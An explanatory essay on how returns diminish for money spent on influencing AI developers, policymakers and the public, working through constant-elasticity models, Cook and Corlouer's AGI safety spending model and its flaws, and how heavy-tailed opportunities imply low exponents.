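# Diminishing returns to spending on influence over AI developers and policy

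## What influence spending buys and how its returns are measured

Influence spending is money used to change what AI developers, policymakers or the public do about AI. It pays for people, access and persuasion. Besides influence spending, funders who want advanced AI to go well also pay for technical research on making AI systems behave safely.

Influence spending has diminishing returns when each additional dollar achieves less than the one before it. A funder with $100 million achieves ten times as much as a funder with $10 million if returns are constant, but may achieve only a little more if returns diminish strongly.

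### The four channels

Community building means recruiting, training and connecting people who may later work on AI safety or policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI is paying outside researchers a monthly stipend from September 2026 to February 2027 and providing mentors from its staff and desk space in Berkeley. This is a slightly imperfect example because the funder is an AI developer rather than an outside organization, and the fellows do technical research while they train. Still, a stipend, a mentor and a group of peers are typical of what spending on community building buys.

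Direct engagement means dealing with the decision-makers themselves. For example, a funder can buy a stake in an AI company and use it to press for safer decisions. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates that such an investment costs around $100 million a year, while one community builder costs around $100,000 a year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

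Direct engagement with policymakers consists of lobbying, briefings and campaigns aimed at particular legislators. In a well-documented case from outside AI, American advocates of health-care reform had set aside tens of millions of dollars by 2007 for grassroots work aimed at key legislators, according to an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act three years later.

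The last channel of influence is the public. In September 2026, the grant-maker Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million for American nonprofits whose projects let workers, artists, students and teachers shape how AI is built and governed.

### Total, average and marginal return

The total return on a budget is all the influence it buys. The average return is that total divided by the dollars spent, and the marginal return is the extra influence from one more dollar. On a graph of influence against spending, the marginal return is the slope of the curve at the current budget. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) points out that nobody can normally observe the true curve, so any claim about returns is about a model of it. Such a model describes expected returns, which can fall steadily even if the true curve steepens in places.

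The returns exponent, ε, is the percentage rise in influence when spending rises by 1%. Write X for spending and I for influence. Then

ε = (dI/dX) × (X/I).

Here dI/dX is the marginal return and I/X is the average return, so ε is the marginal return divided by the average return. Rearranged:

marginal return = ε × average return.

At every point on a smooth curve of influence (I) against spending (X), the elasticity ε is the influence added by the last dollar divided by the average influence per dollar. Constant elasticity also assumes that ε is the same at every budget, so I = kX^ε, where the constant k sets the scale. At ε = 1 the last dollar adds as much influence as the average dollar, and at ε = 0.2 it adds a fifth as much.

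The table below shows how influence changes as a budget grows from $10m to $20m and then to $100m, with the influence from $10m set at 100 units.

| ε | Budget | Total influence | Average return per $1m | Marginal return per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $20m | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $100m | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | $10m | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | $20m | 141 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
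| 0.5 | $100m | 316 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | $10m | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | $20m | 115 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | $100m | 158 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

At ε = 0.2, the last $80m of the largest budget adds about 44 units, less than half of what the first $10m bought. The average return hides much of this decline. A funder who has spent $20m at an average of 5.7 units per million might expect about the same from the next million, but it will add only 1.1.

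A programme can have steeply diminishing returns and a very good average return, so a low exponent does not mean that the funder has overspent. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) works through the algebra for firms that pay for AI agents, and it also applies to influence spending. Suppose the results can be valued in dollars and the funder spends until the last dollar yields exactly one dollar of value. The average dollar has then yielded 1/ε dollars, where ε is the exponent, or $5 at ε = 0.2.

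### What a funder does with the curve

The shape of the curve bears on how much to spend, on which channel, and when.

A sensible funder adds to a budget until the marginal return falls to what the same money could do elsewhere. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, framed this in terms of the "last dollar", the final and least valuable dollar of a foundation's capital. A grant that does less good than that dollar should wait. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It has more recently halved its bar for global health grants, from about 2,000 times the value of a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times. If the bar for influence spending were also halved, the budget under constant elasticity should grow by a factor of 2^(1/(1−ε)), which is 2.4 at ε = 0.2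 and 4 at ε = 0.5.

The choice of channel also depends on marginal returns. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy tries to move money between health and development causes until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. Suppose that community building has returned 10 units per million dollars with an exponent of 0.2, and lobbying 5 units per million with an exponent of 0.5. Multiplying each average return by its exponent gives marginal returns of 2 and 2.5 units per million. The next dollar should therefore go to lobbying, even though lobbying's average return is half as large.

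Diminishing returns also favour splitting money between channels. If two channels have identical curves, a funder with $20m gets more by putting $10m into each than by putting it all into one. *Concave and convex altruism* sets out this result for any two causes whose returns diminish alike. With the table's figures, the even split buys 200 units, while putting everything into one channel buys 141 at ε = 0.5 and 115 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 1, the split makes no difference.

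The same logic applies across years. At ε = 0.2, $100m spent in a single year buys 158 units, while $10m a year for ten years buys 1,000. That comparison ignores interest on unspent money, the decay of influence over time, and the possibility that the decisive moment comes early, such as in year three. Cook and Corlouer built a model that includes all three and found that a funder should spend faster when returns diminish more slowly.

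### One organisation, one channel or the whole field

Whether returns diminish can depend on whether they are measured for a single organisation, a channel or the field as a whole. People often say that returns diminish without specifying which they mean.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) gives reasons to expect a single organisation's returns to decline gradually. An organisation tends to take its best opportunity first, and the next best is usually not much worse. When its main programme can absorb no more money this year, it can still hold a reserve or hire staff for next year. A small organisation may even see increasing returns, depending on how the money arrives. According to a comment on *Returns functions and funding gaps*, a large sum that an organisation can count on lets it take risks, while small unexpected donations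 tend to go to the least valuable item on its list.

A channel can show constant returns even when every organisation in it shows diminishing ones. Take ten identical training programmes, each with an exponent of 0.5. According to the table, a funder who gives $100m to one of them gets 316 units, while a funder who gives $10m to each gets 1,000. This works only if the ten programmes already exist or new ones can start, and if they do not compete for the same recruits. The opposite could easily happen in lobbying, where each of ten groups might find its second meeting with a legislator as useful as its first, but the legislator does not have time for all ten.

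Returns across the field depend on what all funders spend together. Oehlsen holds that most causes show diminishing returns, "especially funding from a single source". Suppose the field's output scales with total spending raised to the power of 0.2. A funder alone in the field gets 100 units from the first $10m and 15 from the second. If others already spend $90m, the same funder gets about 3.3 units from the first $10m and 3.1 from the second. Returns then look nearly constant to that funder, but only because the earlier $90m has already produced the largest gains. A small donor and a dominant one can therefore give quite different accounts of the same field that are both accurate.

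In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, for taking diminishing returns for granted when the aim is to change large institutions. A campaign that needs a majority achieves nothing if it falls just short, and the money that completes the majority is worth more than the money that began it.

### Influence and the good that it does

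Cook and Corlouer define influence as the degree of control that funders have over the development of AGI, whether by "soft" means such as personal connections or "hard" means such as legislation. Their model separates influence from research, meaning the knowledge of how to make AGI safe. It combines the two into a quantity called preparedness, and the chance of a good outcome depends on preparedness.

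If a funder has the attention of every AI company but nobody knows what the companies should do differently, more influence adds very little, even if it is cheap. If the research exists but the companies ignore it, a modest gain in influence could matter a great deal, even though the exponent relating spending to influence is the same in both cases. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success also follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Over some range, each further unit of influence can therefore do more good than the last, even while each further dollar buys less influence.

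Counting the laws a policy campaign gets passed can also overstate what it achieved. According to the essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a modest law often satisfies politicians that they have dealt with a problem and leaves campaigners too tired to push for more. The essay also cites the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, a celebrated win that later Congresses undid piece by piece.

### Why influence is hard to measure

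Health funders can measure different programmes in a common unit. Oehlsen's colleagues use disability-adjusted life years, which add up the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death. They value each one at $100,000 and can compare a malaria programme with a lead-paint campaign. Funders who pay for influence can count meetings held, fellows trained, or clauses added to a bill, but there is no agreed way to convert one of these into another.

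The lack of a unit for influence matters because the exponent ε depends on the unit. Suppose a funder counts contacts inside AI companies, and the number of contacts grows with spending at an exponent of 0.2. Another analyst instead counts pairs of contacts who can back each other up. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of contacts, so this analyst reports an exponent of about 0.4 from the same facts. Both are correct, so a figure for ε means little unless its author says how influence is measured.

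It is also hard to credit a policy success to particular spending. American health-care reform owed its passage to think tanks, academic researchers, state campaigns, business roundtables and general political organising, and the essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review concludes that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. The campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions used comparable methods and had large sums of money, a former vice president and an Oscar-winning film, but the bill never reached the Senate floor. The essay suggests that the difference may have been mainly luck. Because similar inputs led to opposite results, the two campaigns are of little use for estimating how returns change with spending.

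Results also arrive late. The health-care campaign suffered a public defeat in the early 1990s, and an evaluator in 1995 would have put its return near zero, but it won in 2010. Spending on AI influence is even harder to evaluate in one respect, because the outcome funders care about most, whether advanced AI goes well, will happen only once and can't be compared with the outcome under a different budget.

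Estimating ε properly requires comparing influence at two levels of spending with everything else the same. But funders give more when an issue is already rising, so a naive comparison makes the returns look better than they are. Opponents also respond, which makes the returns look worse. GSDRC's *Methodologies for measuring influence*, a review for the British government, found rigorous methods for advocacy and lobbying "still not well developed". European Evaluation Society's *Advocacy evaluation measuring policy influence* (2022) recommends contribution analysis, which assesses whether a campaign plausibly helped without establishing whether it caused the result. That may be enough to decide whether to renew a grant, but it does not show how much influence changes with spending.

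The essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review treats evaluating advocacy as trained judgement rather than science, and as better suited to whole organisations and portfolios than to single projects. Most published exponents are also judgements of this sort, some of them made quickly. The Centre for Effective Altruism quotes Karnofsky's intuition that ten times the money would accomplish "about 2x as much", which implies ε = 0.30, though he meant it only for budgets near the current one. Cook and Corlouer's 0.2 for influence is also a guess, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes" on each of the model's inputs, "sometimes no more".

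## A constant-elasticity model of influence

The exponent of 0.2 that Cook and Corlouer use for influence belongs to a larger equation. They treat influence as a stock: funders hold some amount of it at any given time, add to it by spending, and gradually lose it. Over a year the stock grows by

(spending^η × existing stock^α × competition factor) − (decay rate × existing stock).

In symbols, with I for the stock of influence, x for yearly spending on it, c for the competition factor and λ for the decay rate,

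dI/dt = x^η × I^α × c − λI.

Everything before the minus sign is the new influence that a year's spending buys. The exponent η is the returns exponent, ε, for a single year's spending.

| Term | Best guess | 90% interval | What the best guess means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent, η | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Twice the spending buys 1.15 times the new influence |
| Stock exponent, α | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 | Funders with twice the stock get 1.23 times the new influence from the same spending |
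| Decay rate, λ | 0.25 a year | 0.15 to 3 | Half of the stock disappears in 2.8 years |
| Competition factor, c | 1 in 2015, 0.9 in 2017, 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 for the final value | The same spending eventually buys 2% of what it bought in 2015 |

The numbers are Cook's, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook warns that he gave some inputs only about five minutes' thought, and that warning applies to every row.

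The stock exponent could plausibly be positive or negative. A group with a good reputation wins trust more easily and may get access that others don't. But it may also run out of easy opportunities, or people may become suspicious of a group that is gathering power. Cook expects trust to outweigh suspicion, so his estimate is positive, at 0.3, but his interval extends well below zero.

A funder's influence decays because the AI company it has cultivated may fall behind rivals, or because new companies and researchers dilute the funder's share of the field. The ends of Cook's interval imply half-lives of 4.6 years and less than three months, and his best guess is close to the longer one.

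The competition factor starts in 2015, when Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the area. It falls as other groups try to influence AI developers and as more organisations become capable of building AGI. A new AI company therefore appears in the equation twice, because it makes existing influence less valuable and new influence harder to get.

Cook and Corlouer use a similar equation for safety research, without the competition factor. Cook's exponent for research is 0.3, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.6, and research decays at only 3% a year, a half-life of about 23 years. The gap between 0.2 and 0.3 means little because the intervals overlap almost completely. For research, Cook at least lists data that could help estimate the exponent, such as journal citations and readers' votes on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research.

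### Four ways for influence to become dearer

All four terms can raise the price of influence, but only η represents diminishing returns to spending within a year. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that funders hold 100 units of influence and spend $50m a year. Their spending buys 30 new units, while 25 decay. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | New influence | Decay | Net growth |
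|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| Spending doubles | 34.5 | 25 | +9.5 |
| Spending halves | 26.1 | 25 | +1.1 |
| Funders start with 200 units | 36.9 | 50 | −13.1 |
| Competition factor falls from 1 to 0.6 | 18 | 25 | −7 |
| Decay rate doubles | 30 | 50 | −20 |

The rows for doubled and halved spending depend on η. The other changes would make influence more or less expensive even if funders spent the same amount every year.

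Decay can also hide diminishing returns. In the example, doubling spending raises new influence by only 15% but almost doubles net growth, from 5 units to 9.5. An evaluator who saw only the net figures would infer an exponent of about 0.9 instead of 0.2. When Cook and Corlouer write that doubling spending gives 1.15 times the growth, they mean growth before decay.

A price that rises over the years is also weak evidence about η. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The easier improvements may have come first, which would raise the number of researchers needed over time even if a chip company's second thousand researchers achieve as much this year as its first thousand. In the influence equation, the stock exponent or the competition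 factor would account for this kind of rise.

Cook's figures for the past combine diminishing returns and competition. He guesses that influence spending has grown by 40% a year since 2015, which makes it about 10.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2015. At η = 0.2, that increase multiplies new influence by 1.6, and competition multiplies it by 0.6, for a combined factor of 0.96. Leaving aside any help from the accumulated stock, funders in 2022 therefore bought slightly less new influence than in 2015 with more than ten times the money. New influence per dollar fell by a factor of about 11, with diminishing returns accounting for a factor of 6.6 and competition for a factor of 1.7.

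The competition factor reduces influence more than its description suggests. Cook describes the final value of 0.02 as influence becoming 50 times more expensive. If each dollar bought only what two cents bought before, new influence would fall to 0.02^0.2, or 46% of its original level. But the factor multiplies new influence directly, so new influence falls to 2%. Funders would have to spend 50^5 times as much, or more than 300 million times, to make up for that. Either the long-run competition factor is much too low, or it should multiply spending before the exponent applies. This matters more for the later decades of the model than for the 2020s.

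### One year and the long run

Even with η fixed at 0.2, the long-run exponent can be quite different, because influence bought this year changes the price of influence next year. Suppose that spending and competition stay constant. The stock then settles at the level where new influence just replaces what decays:

x^η × I^α × c = λI.

Solving for I gives

I = (c × x^η / λ)^(1/(1−α)).

The long-run exponent is therefore η/(1−α) = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A funder who permanently doubles yearly spending eventually has a stock about 22% larger. At Cook's decay rate, half of that increase occurs in about four years.

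*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same expression for research. When knowledge grows at a constant rate, the long-run return to research is the exponent on research effort divided by one minus the exponent on existing knowledge.

The long-run exponent is very sensitive to α, the most uncertain exponent in the influence equation. At the bottom of Cook's interval, where α is −0.75, the long-run exponent is only 0.11. At α = 0.8 it is 1, so doubling yearly spending eventually doubles the stock. Above 0.8, spending has increasing long-run returns, even though each year's spending still has steeply diminishing returns because η remains 0.2. A funder could therefore be right both that this year's budget is too large to use well and that a permanently larger budget would be worthwhile.

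Long-run data alone can't separate η from α. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation for technological progress with separate exponents for the number of researchers and the existing level of technology. It cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy between 1930 and 2015. They assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress, which corresponds to η = 1. Under that assumption, all of the slowdown comes from the level of technology, and the estimate corresponds to α = −2.1.

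The long-run exponent from those figures is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Cook's guesses for safety research, η = 0.3 and α = 0, give almost the same exponent, 0.30, but the two sets of assumptions have very different implications for a single year. Doubling this year's research budget raises this year's progress by 23% under Cook's guesses and by 100% under the assumption by Bloom and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because the productivity of an economy and a stock of safety research are different quantities. Still, it shows why a long record of spending and results would not be enough to determine η for influence unless spending rose or fell sharply at some point.

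### What an exponent of 0.2 means for a budget

The next table shows how much new influence different budgets buy in one year, relative to what the current budget buys, when nothing else changes. The last column shows the budget needed to double new influence, which is 2^(1/η) times the current budget.

| η | Half the budget | Twice | 10 times | 1,000 times | Money needed to double new influence |
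|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 4 times |

The budget needed to gain influence twice as fast varies widely across Cook's interval for the elasticity of influence, 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5, a community of funders would have to quadruple its budget, which is expensive but possible. At 0.2 it would need 32 times the money, and at 0.1 about a thousand times. In practice, funders at 0.1 would do better to look for ways to make their influence last longer than to try to buy it faster.

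A low exponent also means that budget cuts reduce influence by less. At η = 0.2, a community that halves its influence budget still gains 87% of the new influence it would have gained that year.

These multiples apply to all influence spending together, because the model has a single funder who controls the whole community's money. Philip Trammell, an economist who has modelled the timing of philanthropic spending, said he did not know whether AI safety is close enough to having one big actor for the model to be a good guide. Cook replied that it probably works well enough, since funders in the field share a goal. He also guessed that their work doesn't much change how AI companies behave. That assumption is a little awkward for a model of influence over AI companies, though he was thinking specifically of whether the companies would respond by putting less effort into safety.

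### The argument from the range of prices

Cook chooses a low η, which implies strongly diminishing returns, mainly because a stake in an AI company costs about a thousand times as much as a community builder.

The argument needs more than the range. Spelled out, it would go roughly like this:

1. Options for buying influence cost anywhere from about $100,000 to about $100m a year.
2. Funders buy the cheap options first and move to the expensive ones as their budgets grow.
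3. The expensive options buy much less influence per dollar than the cheap ones.
4. Therefore each further dollar buys much less influence than the one before, and η is low.

Cook states the first premise and the conclusion. The second premise is reasonable, at least for a young field with little money. The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which is very close to the conclusion.

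The price range alone is compatible with any exponent. Suppose that a $100m investment and a $100,000 community builder are two points on the same returns curve. If the investment buys four times as much influence as the builder, η is 0.2. If it buys 32 times as much, η is 0.5. If it buys 1,000 times as much, returns are constant, and if it buys 5,000 times as much, they are increasing. Choosing between these cases requires an estimate of how much influence each option buys.

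Freight vehicles also span a thousandfold range in price, from perhaps $50,000 for a van to $50m for a ship. But a ship is often the cheaper way to move a tonne of goods a long way, so the price range is a poor reason to expect diminishing returns to spending on transport.

The price of one option also differs from the size of a budget, because a funder can split a budget across many cheaper options. A funder with $100m could buy one stake in an AI company or pay for a thousand community builders. In the second case, whether returns diminish depends on how many good community builders the funder can find and how much their work overlaps.

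The range may even be slight evidence against a low η. If well-informed funders pay for both community builders and stakes in AI companies in the same year, they presumably expect the last dollar spent on each to do about as much good. Cook could answer that good community builders are scarce, so funders buy stakes only once they can't find more people to hire. That would support a low η, but the evidence would be the shortage of people rather than the price of the stakes.

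Cook also reads η as a version of the 80/20 rule, in which a small part of the spending produces most of the results. That reading has the same gap, because it assumes without argument that some spending buys more influence per dollar than other spending.

### Is a fourfold gain from a thousandfold budget believable?

At η = 0.2, a field that spends $100m a year gains new influence only four times as fast as a field that spends $100,000. One community builder would achieve a quarter as much as a thousand community builders or a large stake in a leading AI company.

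Put another way, the best $100,000 in a $100m budget would produce 25% of the year's new influence, about 250 times as much per dollar as the budget's average. This can happen in hindsight, since one adviser whom the head of an AI company trusts might well matter more than hundreds of organisers. But funders can't reliably identify that adviser in advance, and a typical first community builder doesn't have that kind of access. A thousand builders in different cities and universities would have to duplicate nearly all of each other's work to produce only four times the influence of one.

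An exponent of 0.2 is hard to believe at the bottom of the range. The problem comes from using one exponent for every budget. A constant-elasticity curve with an exponent below 1 gets steeper and steeper as spending approaches zero, so it always implies that the first few dollars have an enormous effect. If returns were instead constant up to $5m a year and the exponent were 0.2 only above that, a $100m budget would buy 91 times as much new influence as a $100,000 budget, rather than the four times implied by using 0.2 throughout.

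The exponent could still be roughly right near funders' actual budgets. Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders had spent $167m on influence by 2022. With growth of 40% a year, that implies about $50m in the latest year. The model's recommended spending rates would raise this to between $100m and $700m a year, so the curve has to hold over about a 14-fold range, not a thousandfold one. Over that range, new influence rises to at most 1.7 times its current level if η = 0.2, and 3.7 times if η = 0.5. Both seem possible, and the price argument gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

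Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that η may also change over time. They think funders have too few projects that can absorb a lot of money and too few staff who can vet projects, and that grant-makers could ease both shortages by starting new projects. But η is constant in the model.

### The unit of money

Trammell also pointed out an error that makes some of the model's results depend on whether money is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. The error concerns what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a short period in which funders know AGI is about to arrive and can spend part of their remaining money at once.

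Cook sets different exponents for this period, 0.1 for influence and 0.05 for research. He expects some panic and wasted effort, and expects AI companies to be less willing to listen to outsiders. He also lists reasons why returns could improve, such as a clearer idea of what AGI will look like and greater openness to safety work, but he judges these reasons weaker.

Exponents behave differently above and below 1:

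| Number | Raised to 0.2 | Raised to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

A lower exponent gives a lower result for numbers above 1 but a higher result for numbers between 0 and 1, so the effect of the exponent can depend on the unit of spending. If the model measures spending in millions of dollars, a budget of $500,000 is 0.5, and an exponent of 0.2 appears to buy more influence than an exponent of 0.3. If it measures spending in dollars, the same budget is 500,000, and the lower exponent appears to buy much less influence (14 versus 51).

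This does no harm as long as η stays the same, because the unit cancels out of any comparison between two budgets. Doubling spending at η = 0.2 gives 1.15 times the new influence in any currency. It becomes a problem when a model compares spending at different exponents, as Cook and Corlouer's does for spending before and after the alarm.

For example, suppose that funders spend $400m a year on influence, and that the alarm changes η from 0.2 to 0.1 and nothing else. If spending is measured in dollars, the model implies that it buys 14% as much new influence after the alarm as before. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, the figure is 55%, and in billions, 110%.

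Cook accepted that this was an error but thought it did little damage, because the main results assume that funders spend nothing after an alarm. The model also counts in millions and starts with capital of several thousand million, so a lower exponent at least reduces returns, as he intended. He is right that it reduces them, but the size of the reduction depends partly on the choice of millions as the unit, and this affects the results that include an alarm. Cook and Corlouer report that a six-month alarm improves the outcome by 36% on the model's measure and a one-year alarm by 56%. Cook has since called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said that he had not recomputed the results.

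As a fix, he proposes keeping the same η after the alarm and multiplying the returns by a constant, k. Spending after the alarm would then be k times as effective as spending before it, whatever unit is used. The drawback is losing the idea behind the lower exponents, that the amount of money matters less once the alarm has sounded.

Economists have a more general repair. Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, discuss the same problem in formulas that relate a country's output to its labour and capital. They compare it to Newton's law of gravitation, where the value of the constant depends on whether someone measures in metres or in feet. The standard remedy, which De Jong proposed in 1967, is to divide each quantity by its value at some agreed baseline. For influence spending, this gives

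new influence = new influence at the baseline × (spending / baseline spending)^η.

With a baseline of $50m a year, 0.5 and 2 in the table stand for $25m and $100m, or the equivalent in any other currency. With a lower exponent, funders lose less by halving the budget and gain less by doubling it, which is what diminishing returns should mean. The curves for different exponents all meet at $50m and differ only in shape. Funders could also keep a lower exponent after a fire alarm if they said how much influence the baseline budget would buy then.

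Testing how much η matters requires the same care. Cook and Corlouer test exponents of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for influence and find that funders should spend faster when the exponent is higher. But without a baseline, raising η from 0.1 to 0.3 also makes the current $50m budget more productive, by a factor of 2.2 if spending is measured in millions of dollars and 35 if it is measured in dollars. Part of the change in their recommended spending may therefore come from this overall increase in productivity rather than from returns that diminish more slowly.

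## How a heavy-tailed spread of opportunities produces diminishing returns

The kind of 80/20 split Cook has in mind produces diminishing returns if funders can identify the best opportunities and pay for them first. The exponent then depends on how uneven the opportunities are.

### From the spread of opportunities to the exponent

Suppose that a funder could list every dollar it might spend on influence and write beside each one how much influence it would buy. Call this figure q, the dollar's cost-effectiveness. If a few entries account for much of the total, the list is heavy-tailed, and the usual formula for such a list is the Pareto distribution. The share of dollars with a cost-effectiveness of at least q is then

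x = (q_min / q)^a,

where q_min is the lowest cost-effectiveness on the list and a is the tail index. With a = 2, a quarter of the dollars are at least twice as good as the worst one, and 1% are at least ten times as good. A lower a makes exceptional dollars more common.

The funder starts at the top of the list and works down. Solving for q gives the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar after the funder has spent a share x of the list:

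q = q_min × x^(−1/a).

This is the marginal return. Adding up the marginal returns from the first dollar onwards gives a total of

q_min × x^(1 − 1/a) / (1 − 1/a).

Dividing by the total for the whole list, where x = 1, leaves x^(1 − 1/a). The best 10% of the dollars, for example, yield 0.1^(1 − 1/a) of the benefit. This is a constant-elasticity curve with

ε = 1 − 1/a.

Under an 80/20 rule, the top fifth of spending yields 80% of the benefit, so 0.2^ε = 0.8, which gives ε ≈ 0.14 and a ≈ 1.16. Cook's guess of ε = 0.2 implies a = 1.25, and the top fifth then yields about 72% of the benefit.

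| Tail index, a | Exponent, ε | Benefit from the top 1% of dollars | Benefit from the top 20% | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.1 | 63% | 85% | 46% |
| 1.16 | 0.14 | 53% | 80% | 45% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 40% | 72% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 29% |
| 2.67 | 0.625 | 6% | 37% | 23% |

The derivation works only if a is above 1. If a is 1 or below, the best opportunities are so good that the total is infinite unless there is an upper limit on how good an opportunity can be.

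The heavy tail has to be in influence per dollar, not influence per project. If one of ten advocacy groups produces 80% of the influence but also spends 80% of the money, every dollar buys the same influence and returns are constant. A funder who sees that a few grantees account for most of its successes therefore has to check how much those grantees cost before inferring anything about ε.

The spread may not follow a Pareto distribution. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* looks at five published compilations of cost-effectiveness estimates, which cover American social policy, British public health and global health. All five are roughly log-normal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and one standard deviation is a factor of five to ten.

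A log-normal spread is also very uneven, but less so at the extreme top. With a standard deviation at the lower end of that range, and assuming that every intervention can absorb the same amount of money, the top fifth of interventions yields 78% of the benefit, close to the 80/20 rule. The top 1% yields only 24%, compared with 53% under the matching Pareto distribution. The exponent falls as the funder works down the list, from about 0.49 after the first 1% of the money to 0.27 after 20% and 0.14 after half. A falling exponent fits influence spending better than a constant exponent of 0.2, which makes the first few dollars implausibly effective.

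Open Philanthropy warns that errors in the estimates make any spread look wider than it is. If errors accounted for half of the variance in the example, the true share of the top fifth would be about 62% instead of 78%. Calculating ε from published estimates will therefore tend to overstate how fast returns diminish. None of the five compilations covers influence over AI.

### Two meanings of η

Favaloro and Berger (2021), in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, describe how Open Philanthropy models returns to giving through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes. Their η, which is not comparable to Cook's, is the curvature of returns, and they set it at 0.375. Marginal cost-effectiveness is proportional to spending raised to the power −0.375, so doubling spending cuts the value of the last dollar by 23%.

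Adding up those marginal returns gives a total proportional to spending raised to the power 0.625, so ε = 0.625. In general, ε is one minus the curvature, and under a Pareto distribution the curvature is 1/a.

A higher η means faster diminishing returns for Favaloro and Berger but slower ones for Cook. Under Favaloro and Berger's definition, an η of 0.375 implies that doubling GiveWell's funding multiplies its benefits by 1.54. Misreading 0.375 as a returns exponent would give 1.30 instead. Misreading Cook's 0.2 as a curvature would raise the multiplier from 1.15 to 1.74.

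Favaloro and Berger expect returns to diminish more steeply for research and advocacy than for GiveWell's charities, because research and advocacy depend more on people. By default, they assume logarithmic returns for such work, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of benefit and halves the marginal return. This is a curvature of 1, compared with 0.375 for GiveWell's charities and Cook's guess of 0.8 for influence.

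When the curvature is 1, influence grows with the logarithm of spending, and the exponent ε varies with the budget. If influence starts at a minimum budget X₀, the exponent at budget X is 1/ln(X/X₀). This falls as the budget grows but stays above zero, so more money still adds influence. If the first useful influence comes at $340,000 a year, for example, the exponent is 0.37 at $5m, 0.20 at $50m and 0.14 at $500m.

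At roughly the current level of influence spending, Cook's guess and the logarithmic default can give the same answer. They also stay fairly close at larger budgets. Raising the budget from $50m to $700m multiplies influence by 1.7 with a constant exponent of 0.2 and by 1.5 on this logarithmic curve. But this agreement is weak evidence for either, because both are priors and the $340,000 starting point was invented to make them agree.

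Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, illustrate the difference between the two types of work. A charity that distributes bednets might achieve 1,100 units of benefit per dollar with its first $10m and 1,000 with its next $10m, because it can move on to a place with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might achieve 2,000 with its first $10m and 500 with its next, because too few suitable specialists are looking for jobs. These figures imply exponents of about 0.93 and 0.32. They are only illustrative, but they show how a funder can expect steeply diminishing returns in a people-intensive field and still prefer to make its first grants there.

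### One policy goal of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives two separate theoretical arguments for logarithmic returns, which are Favaloro and Berger's default.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a single goal with a fixed but unknown price. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches that price, at which point the goal is fully achieved. The paper is mainly about research questions, but it also mentions systemic change through political lobbying.

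Suppose that a law requiring safety tests for AI models could take anywhere from $100,000 to $1bn of advocacy, and that the advocates have no idea where in that range the price lies. It is then natural to give each tenfold step the same probability. The four steps, from $100,000 to $1m and so on, have a 25% chance each. Write x for the lowest plausible price, y for the highest and z for the money spent. The chance of success by the time advocates have spent z is

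log(z/x) / log(y/x).

This gives 25% at $1m, 50% at $10m and 75% at $100m, so each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points. Before the campaign begins, the advocates should expect the next $1m after the first $10m to add about one percentage point, and the next $1m after the first $100m to add about 0.1 percentage points.

The actual outcome jumps from failure to success when spending reaches the price. The expected outcome rises smoothly only because the price is unknown. Once someone learns the price, the logarithmic curve no longer applies, because spending any less than that achieves nothing.

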